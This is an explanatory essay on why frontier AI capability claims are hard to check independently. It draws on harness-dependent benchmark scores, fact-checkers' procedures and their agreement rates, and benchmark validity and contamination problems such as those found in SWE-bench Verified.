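# Why claims about frontier AI capabilities are hard to verify independently

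## What a capability claim says and what would count as checking it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can, or cannot, do some kind of task. Most such claims come from the companies that build the models, usually on the day a model goes on sale, and customers, investors, journalists and governments often act on them before anyone else has tested the model. An outsider can check some of these claims in minutes but has no way to check others, and for a few it is unclear what would count as checking them.

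*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Anyone checking a capability claim therefore has to know which conditions it refers to. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar environments level by level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

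The gap came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles and controls things like which notes the model can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its own standard harness. With OpenAI's harness, it too got 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI disclosed the switch in a footnote. It had changed two settings, which were meant to "better match real-world performance" and were not aimed at this test in particular. Both scores are correct even though they are 37 points apart, so the claim "Astra gets 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. A complete claim would also specify the rest of the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading.

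### Some vocabulary

An AI model learns its behaviour from data and stores it in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an independent auditing profession, includes any model that is at most one year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, calls only Astra "our new frontier model" and presents Sol as the model for everyday work. But *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Sol level with September's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had introduced as the world's most intelligent model, so Sol is also a frontier model by the one-year rule.

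A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score, which needs a date because it can change. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 in OpenAI's September table and about 57 in Artificial Analysis' November article, probably because the tester had changed what goes into the index, not because the model had got worse.

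The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can only send requests to the model through the developer's service. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, counts version-locked copies among the advantages of open weights, which let two testers be sure that they ran the same model. Testers of a closed model have to trust the company on that point, and OpenAI warns that the versions it tested may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that the public uses.

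Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, which they write themselves and release with the model they are selling. A system card is the closest thing to a standard reference on a closed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on training data, use of the models inside OpenAI, biological, chemical and hacking abilities, the models' ability to improve AI, and safeguards.

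An outside evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims. Some are companies or foundations with their own benchmarks, such as Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize. Others are nonprofits or government bodies that get early or deeper access by agreement with the developer.

### Five kinds of claim

Capability claims fall into five kinds, based on the evidence a checker would need. This grouping is more useful than grouping by subject. Claims about hacking, mathematics and biology call for different experts, but the subject is a poor guide to whether anyone can check the claim.

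Capability claims are easiest to check when they come with an output that anyone can inspect. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and OpenAI published proofs that a computer can check. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes. Doing so requires neither access to the model nor trust in OpenAI. But checking an output doesn't show how it was produced. OpenAI also published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240, and wrote that Astra "helped establish" it. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, but it contains no evidence of how much Astra contributed, how many attempts failed, or how much a person steered the work.

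The second kind is a score of a released model on a public test, such as GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The checker needs the questions, paid access to the model and an exact description of the test setup. These checks can also be expensive. ARC Prize's run of Astra with the standard harness cost about $26,000.

Some claims report scores on private tests or scores of unreleased models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 63.9% of its "Internal Database Migration Tasks", against 42.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can use the model but do not have the tasks. With an unreleased model, they may have the tasks but cannot use the model. This is not rare, since Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than those they sell. Casual readers can be misled because these scores look like public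 ones. OpenAI prints the database result in the same table as several outside benchmarks, with the same number of decimals. There are good reasons to keep a test private. OpenAI built one hacking test from software flaws found in the previous three months, because older ones might have been in the model's training data. Publishing such a test would let outsiders check the score, but the next model might then learn the answers in training.

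A fourth kind of claim concerns effects inside the company. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates from the company's internal data that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now improves them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Checking this requires company records and interviews with staff. Testing the finished product can't show whether faster improvement came from more computing power, more people or better AI help, because the product looks the same in each case.

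The last kind of claim is a forecast, such as a probability of harm. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could, if left unchecked, "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". No record inside Anthropic settles whether he is right. A checker can test the premises, some of which are claims of the fourth kind, and ask how the harm is supposed to come about. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that without a worked-out model of how an ability leads to harm, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

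Real announcements mix these up. For example, OpenAI says that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. The evidence is a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks; results on OpenAI's internal tests; and expert trials of a version without the usual safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot get. The threshold is partly a forecast, because "Critical" means, in the summary by Bengio and colleagues, that a model could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Checking OpenAI's statement therefore requires answering at least three questions, and a yes to the first does not imply a yes to the others.

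### Four things called verification

"Independently verified" is a phrase that companies, evaluators and reporters all like, and it covers at least four activities that establish different things.

One way to check a capability claim is to rerun the same test with the same model, tasks and setup. ARC Prize did this when it ran Astra with OpenAI's harness and got the same number as OpenAI. A successful rerun shows that the developer reported its result correctly, but not that the test measures the ability in its title, which benchmarks often fail to do.

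Another way to check a claim is to test the same ability differently. Artificial Analysis does this by running new models on its own set of benchmarks. Some of the teams that OpenAI brings in before a release do it too, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as open-ended testing using their own methods. Agreement between two different tests is better evidence of a real ability than any number of reruns of one test. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The gap between ARC Prize's 62.7% and OpenAI's 99.9% shows that the ability depends on the harness, but it does not refute OpenAI's score or settle whether OpenAI misled anyone.

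A third activity is to audit the developer's records. The auditor runs few or no tests and instead examines what the company did and found. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Although the weights were about to become public, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment, which needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the large developers have.

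An audit's value depends on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels on that basis. In January 2026 they placed the best current audits at the lowest level. The highest level would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Finally, someone can certify that a company followed a stated procedure. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "audit", which Bengio and colleagues define as a formal review of whether an organisation complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. For a developer, the procedure might be the list of tests that its own safety framework promises before each release. Certification works well where the procedure is known to be good, but a developer can also be correctly certified for following a poor one. Taylor, who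 helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, points to the American standards agency NIST, which has validated encryption products against a published standard since 1995. Frontier AI has no standard that is as settled. The AI Security Institute, writing before February 2025, thought the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and a year or so later Brundage and colleagues still called the standards for outside assessment "nascent".

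None of these activities can replace another. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its hacking tests as promised without confirming the scores, and a tester can reproduce the scores without showing that the safeguards will hold.

### The best witness has a stake

All four activities are harder because the party with the best evidence usually has an interest in the answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know which data went into training, what safety problems came up, and how the model did on internal tests, while others mostly do not. Outsiders cannot get around this by building a copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies can draw on inside access in their statements but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while independent assessors may have that credibility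 but often lack the access.

The press depends on the same few sources. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a November report for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) observe that details about the technology and its risks have come "primarily" from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves on safety. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, which would help competitors or people who want to build weapons. But readers still lack that evidence, whatever the reason for withholding it.

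A developer gains from overstating what its model can do, because capable models sell, and from understating how dangerous the model is, because danger invites regulation, lawsuits and delay. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by discounting every claim a little. In some fields, the capability is also the danger. A model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, so admitting that the model is dangerous can also advertise it.

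A reader could cite Anthropic's conduct in 2026 as evidence that the company plays up the danger of AI or that it plays it down. In August it published a risk report. METR, which saw a private version and other internal data, found that the report "overall understates" how fast Anthropic's development was speeding up, according to Chan and Huamani. In September Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged the whole industry to slow down. By early November the company was preparing a stock market flotation that might become the largest ever.

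A company's statements deserve somewhat more trust when they go against its own interest, because it has little to gain from inventing them. For example, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend, but conceded in the same announcement that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the tests behind this admission were OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't tell from it whether monitoring became even harder than OpenAI reported.

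## How fact-checkers work and how often they agree

"Fact-checking" used to mean the work of magazine staff who confirmed a story's details before it went to press. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, describe a newer kind, in which journalists publish a report on whether a claim already in circulation is true. It started on American websites such as Snopes, which has checked online rumours since the 1990s, and PolitiFact, which has rated politicians' statements since 2007. Claims about AI capabilities also circulate widely and influence decisions, so fact-checkers could in principle check them in the same way, but each step requires something that a checker of AI claims may not have.

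### From claim to verdict

In 2022 a claim spread that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, and both Snopes and PolitiFact checked it. The procedure worked well in this case because congressional pay is on the public record.

Fact-checkers first choose a claim to check. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact's staff look through speeches, news stories, advertisements and social media for statements that are verifiable, significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread. The pay claim qualifies, and so would most announcements of a new AI model.

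Fact-checkers then set aside opinions and predictions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes software that monitors the news and social media for other fact-checking desks. The software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. It sorts claims by type and discards predictions, because nobody can verify them yet. The remaining claims have to be about the past or present. This step removes many of the most widely quoted statements about AI, including forecasts of harm.

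Next, the checker finds the original wording in a transcript, recording or post, because paraphrases often drop conditions. For example, anyone who repeated OpenAI's 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra without its footnote left out that OpenAI had used its own harness.

The checker also asks the speaker for evidence. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body, requires its members to do this, with some exceptions, in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. If the speaker doesn't reply, the check should go ahead anyway, which is only possible if the evidence also exists somewhere else.

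Fact-checkers could check the claim about congressional pay against public records. Salaries had not changed since 2009, and the 2022 spending bill showed that lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) must use primary sources where they can, check each key element against more than one named source, and tell readers about any interests those sources have. PolitiFact also bans anonymous sources. But the IFCN waives the two-source rule where only one relevant source exists. For a score on a company's private test, that source is the company, so a fact-checker could follow all the IFCN's rules and still have only the developer's word for the score.

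Most desks then choose a label from a verdict scale. PolitiFact's scale has six: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. A PolitiFact journalist told the American Press Institute that the reporter proposes a label and three editors vote on it. The labels need definitions that different people apply in the same way, which is hard to achieve. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed on every fact about the pay claim, but Snopes rated it False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because of the office budgets. Graves and Amazeen call rating scales the most contentious divide in the field, and some desks refuse to use them.

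Finally, the desk publishes its verdict with enough detail for readers to repeat the work, and corrects it if it is wrong. The IFCN allows members to withhold details that would endanger a source, but has no exception for trade secrets. However careful METR was, it would have trouble meeting this standard with its assessment of Anthropic, because the assessment drew on the company's internal data.

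### Checking by crowd

Professional fact-checking is slow, and some readers distrust the people who do it. Community Notes, on the social network X, uses volunteers instead. They write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a simple majority isn't enough.

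X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers who usually disagrees from their past ratings, using a model that is roughly:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings so far. If a note has a viewpoint of +1, raters at +1 will tend to like it and raters at −1 will tend to dislike it. The last term accounts for that pattern, so praise from the +1 raters does little to raise the note's helpfulness value. But if the raters at −1 like the note too, the last term can't account for their ratings, and the helpfulness value goes up. X displays notes whose helpfulness value is high enough.

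*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler method, averaging a crowd's ratings. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged, while 1,128 Americans rated the same articles after seeing only the headline and opening. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched each other.

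So crowds can do well when ordinary knowledge is enough to spot a dubious story. It is less clear that they would help with AI claims. Raters on the left and right could all find a note about OpenAI's database migration test helpful even if none of them had seen the test. The Community Notes rule filters out partisan notes, but it doesn't give raters evidence they lack.

### How often two desks agree

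Reliable fact-checkers should reach the same verdict on the same claim. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, tested this on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. She collected 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which awards one to four "Pinocchios" for falsehood. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two outlets agreed well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False.

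An earlier draft of the same study made the fact-checkers look much worse. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), a blog post that quotes the draft's abstract, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim called much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of claims on which two raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, two raters who agreed on 64% of claims, and would have agreed on 25% by chance, would have a kappa of 0.52. Basic kappa also treats all disagreements equally, so Half True against Mostly False counts as much as True against False.

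Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a far more favourable result with a larger sample. They collected 11,639 checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022, and software found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The desks gave the same rating to 521 and different ratings to 228. Lee and colleagues then went through the 228 by hand:

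| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra labels, such as Scam or Satire | 98 |
| The desks focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One desk checked earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction was about whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and have his citizenship revoked. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Both desks had Carson's exact sentence, but that didn't settle the matter.

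One conflict in 749 probably understates the disagreement. The pay-rise verdicts are among the 59 differences of focus, and a reader who saw only the labels would reasonably think that the desks disagreed. If all 59 count as disagreements and the 57 mismatched pairs are excluded, the rate is about 9%, which is still low. The matching software also made mistakes. When Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested it on Lim's hand-matched data, a quarter of its matches were wrong, according to the study's *Matching claims appendix*. At that rate, about 190 of the 749 pairs would be false matches. The manual review found 57, but it covered only the pairs with different ratings. Many of the others may be among the 521 "agreements", since two different false rumours that are both labelled False would be counted as agreeing.

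Markowitz and colleagues also compared the Post and PolitiFact, using Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the Post's database of his false and misleading claims. Lim had found little overlap, but here the Post had tried to catalogue everything false that Trump said, and its list of 30,573 entries would overlap with almost anyone's.

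PolitiFact and The Washington Post agreed only moderately on how bad each statement was. Across the 109 statements that both rated, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They almost always agreed about statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post gave a nearly random number of Pinocchios to those that PolitiFact rated Half True. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating, to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

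Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement between PolitiFact and the Post on whether statements were true or false at all. Part of this agreement is built into the comparison, because the Post's database contains only statements it judged false or misleading. Any statement in it that PolitiFact also rated false automatically counts as an agreement. The 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True are a better test, and only one of them was in the Post's database.

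These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Fact-checkers often choose different claims to check. When they check the same one, they usually agree on whether it is basically true, but often differ by one step on the rating scale. Researchers therefore find moderate agreement when they keep all the labels separate and high agreement when they merge them. Agreement also depends on the type of claim. Many of the viral rumours Snopes checks are simply false, while presidential candidates word their claims carefully.

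Many capability claims would fall in the middle of the rating scale. Two competent fact-checking desks could agree on every detail of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and still choose different labels for OpenAI's claim, so a sentence stating both scores and the harness used for each would be more useful than any label.

### The argument over the method

Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that the problem lies in fact-checkers' methods, not only in their labels. They object that fact-checkers give a single rating to statements that contain several facts, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. In their view, fact-checkers assume that political facts are unambiguous, and so treat reasonable disagreement as lying.

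Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had drawn some of their examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had not quantified some of their criticisms. In her own data, fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports similar results for 150 claims from campaign advertisements in 2008 and 2012, with every combination of fact-checkers agreeing at least 95% of the time. But Graves and Amazeen point out that studies of agreement reach very different conclusions depending on which claims they examine and how they convert one fact-checker's rating scale into another's.

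Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, correctly answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with each other. Markowitz and colleagues provide a little evidence against this worry. They rechecked ten of Trump's statements without looking at any published fact-checks, and all four of them agreed on eight, while three agreed on the other two. But ten statements is a very small sample, and both fact-checking desks had already checked all ten.

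Fact-checkers may be less naive than their critics suppose. *Anatomy of a fact check*, a study based on observing them at work, describes them as relying on whether the facts fit together when no single authority can settle a question. This helps only if the facts come from independent sources. Ten news stories that all repeat one system card will agree with each other, but their agreement doesn't confirm the card's claims.

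Uscinski and Butler's complaint about compound statements applies to claims about AI. For example, if a fact-checker gave a single label to OpenAI's statement that Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, readers couldn't tell which parts of the statement anyone had checked.

### Language models as fact-checkers

AI models could in theory make up for the shortage of human checkers. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of claims the model gave that label that PolitiFact had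 rated the same way, and recall is the share of claims PolitiFact gave that label that the model labeled correctly. A perfect score is 1.

Models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited any pages.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, chosen from a database by their similarity to the claim. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90, and the models improved by 233% on average. They conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it.

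The experiment doesn't quite show that, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the one about the claim it had to judge was among them 98% of the time, so the model only had to recognise that summary and copy the label. At least part of the gain from web search has a similar explanation, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Finding an existing fact-check is useful for catching repeats of old falsehoods, but it is very different from checking a new claim.

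The low scores are also a poor guide to current AI, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have come out since. Matching PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale is also a harsh standard, since Lim found that even the Washington Post's professional fact-checkers agreed with PolitiFact much less in the middle of the scale. But a better model would still need evidence. On the day a developer announces a new score, there is no earlier verdict to look up, and the web may contain little except the announcement and articles repeating it.

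### Who checks claims about AI?

Fact-checking desks are unlikely to take on much of this work soon. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 started. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, so nobody can repeat Lim's comparison on new statements.

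A plausible guess is that when these desks cover AI, they mostly check fake images and videos rather than claims about what models can do. For example, a list of videos from PolitiFact includes one about an AI-altered image that led to false claims about the shooter in Charlie Kirk's death. Such fakes also suit the procedure better, because a checker can look for the original picture. Confirming the guess would require counting published fact-checks by subject.

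Reporters write far more about AI than fact-checkers do. Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news, told Straight Arrow in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that he had noticed a trend of reporters accepting developers' claims without serious scrutiny. In the same article, journalism professor Marisa Porto blamed speed, saying that newsrooms rarely go back to ask whether a product worked because by then they have moved on to the next one.

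Kapoor, Schellmann and Sen, a computer scientist and two journalists, reached a similar view in a guide for reporters in the Columbia Journalism Review. They wrote that, in their analysis of AI news, reporters commonly repeated what a model's maker had said. The guide doesn't give a figure, and Simon was describing an impression. The two accounts together are decent evidence that the problem is common, but they don't show how common, or whether it has got better or worse as models have improved.

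The guide also has examples of reporters who did check. The Dallas Morning News investigated Social Sentinel, a company that claimed to detect from students' social media posts whether they were at risk of harming themselves. Outside experts told its reporters that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. In Rotterdam, journalists examined the model and training data behind a welfare fraud detector and found that the detector did little better than random guessing.

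Checks like these can come very late. In 2016 Epic, a large American health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without any independent validation. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised. A year later, after a series of investigations by Stat News, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A frontier model would probably be off the market long before a check that came five years after its release.

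When reporters manage to check a claim about a frontier model quickly, it is often because a specialist has already done the testing. Constantin's article about Astra's harness, for example, relied on ARC Prize's own runs of the model.

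## What a benchmark score does and does not show

Specialists mostly test AI models with benchmarks. A benchmark score can be correct while a claim based on it is false. For example, a developer might correctly report that its model solved 80% of the tasks in a programming benchmark, then say that the model can do a programmer's job, which doesn't follow.

### From a score to a job

The claims in this table get broader from top to bottom. Each follows from the one above it only if the assumption beside it holds.

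| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| The model's code passed the automatic tests on 80% of the tasks | The developer reported the score correctly |
| The model solved 80% of the tasks | The tests pass correct code and fail incorrect code |
| It would solve about 80% of similar tasks that are new to it | It did not see the answers in training |
| It can fix most faults in real software | The tasks are a fair sample of real faults |
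| It is good at software engineering | Fixing faults takes the same skills as the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build |
| It can do a software engineer's job | It copes with vague instructions, and is reliable enough that nobody has to check everything |

A rerun tests only the first assumption. The last two claims may be impossible to settle until somebody defines "good at software engineering".

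*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from psychology between criteria and constructs. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality that a tester has to infer, such as mathematical reasoning. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve the textbook problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

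Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports a particular reading of a score. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds:

- Content validity is about coverage. Olympiad problems cover several branches of mathematics but very little of the common sense that people also count as reasoning.
- Criterion validity means that the score goes along with some other result that people care about. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, would have it if models with higher GPQA scores also did better on the qualifying exams that PhD students take.
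- Construct validity means that the test measures the whole of the abstract quality and nothing else. An Olympiad score lacks it as a measure of reasoning if a model can get the score by recalling similar problems.
- External validity means that the result holds in other settings. A model that does well on multiple-choice science questions may do worse when it has to write out the answers.
- Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the test. The EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, so a bad benchmark could put a dangerous model in the wrong class.

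Construct validity is the hardest of these to establish. One approach is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if MATH and AIME 2024 both measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should converge to some degree. The simplest mathematical model of this idea is a latent factor model. With a single ability, it looks like this:

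score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *d*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ × *a*ᵢ + error

Here *a*ᵢ is the model's ability, *w*ⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and *d*ⱼ is how easy the benchmark is. If a set of maths benchmarks all measure the same thing, one ability should explain most of the variation in their scores (convergent validity). That ability should explain much less of the variation in translation scores, for example (discriminant validity). The second condition is harder to meet for AI because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so maths and translation scores would rise together even if the two tests measured different skills.

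Whether a benchmark is valid therefore depends on what is being inferred from its scores. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." GPQA scores may be good evidence of how well a model answers multiple-choice science questions but poor evidence of its general reasoning ability.

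### What 445 benchmarks have in common

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with these problems. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts answered a set of questions about each.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of the 445 |
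|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Some of these figures make the benchmarks look better than they are. Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and the evidence of construct validity was sometimes only the designers' suggestion that their test was closer to what users want. At least 27% of the benchmarks used material partly because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good AIME score is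 a poor guide to performance on awkward numbers.

The missing statistics matter most when a developer claims a narrow lead. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* tasks right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is about 1.8 percentage points. A model that scores 81% may therefore be no better than one that scores 79%.

The review has its own measurement problems. When two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52. This is about the same as the figure for PolitiFact and the Washington Post in Lim's draft, though Bean and colleagues used a different version of the statistic. The review's percentages also cover only conference papers up to 2024, and may not hold for the private tests that developers build today.

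### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified shows what can go wrong even with a carefully checked benchmark. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task was a reported problem that a programmer had already fixed. The model got the report and the code from before the fix, and had to write its own fix. Hidden tests then checked whether the problem was gone and everything else still worked.

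Some of SWE-bench's hidden tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on the new version routinely when announcing frontier models.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Others were too broad. One task described a single problem, but its tests also checked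 the fixes for two more.

The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and those are more likely to be faulty. About 82 were, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the other tasks are sound, a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further real improvement.

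GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth about 6 points on a 500-task benchmark. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that the parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public code that AI developers also use for training.

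To find out how far contamination went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models on every task. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could try different prompts over 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model judged how much new detail came out, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly from a short hint.

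This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the answers. OpenAI published the prompts, so readers don't have to rely on its word alone. The method can't show how much the leaked answers raised the scores. It can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned something useful from a text it can't recite.

Another approach is to use material that is too new to be in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this by testing GPT-6 Astra on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, and on a sequel that came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the results don't show that Astra plays the new game better, but they do suggest that its skill at the old one doesn't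 come only from reading about it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding some contamination in it, but much less than in the old benchmark. No model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. SWE-bench Pro may not stay useful for long either. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on it by June 2026, about where scores on the old benchmark had stalled.

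Other benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified also have problems. Epoch AI reviews other people's benchmarks, and in October it rated one as verified and three as flawed. For four more, it couldn't find enough information to reach a verdict.

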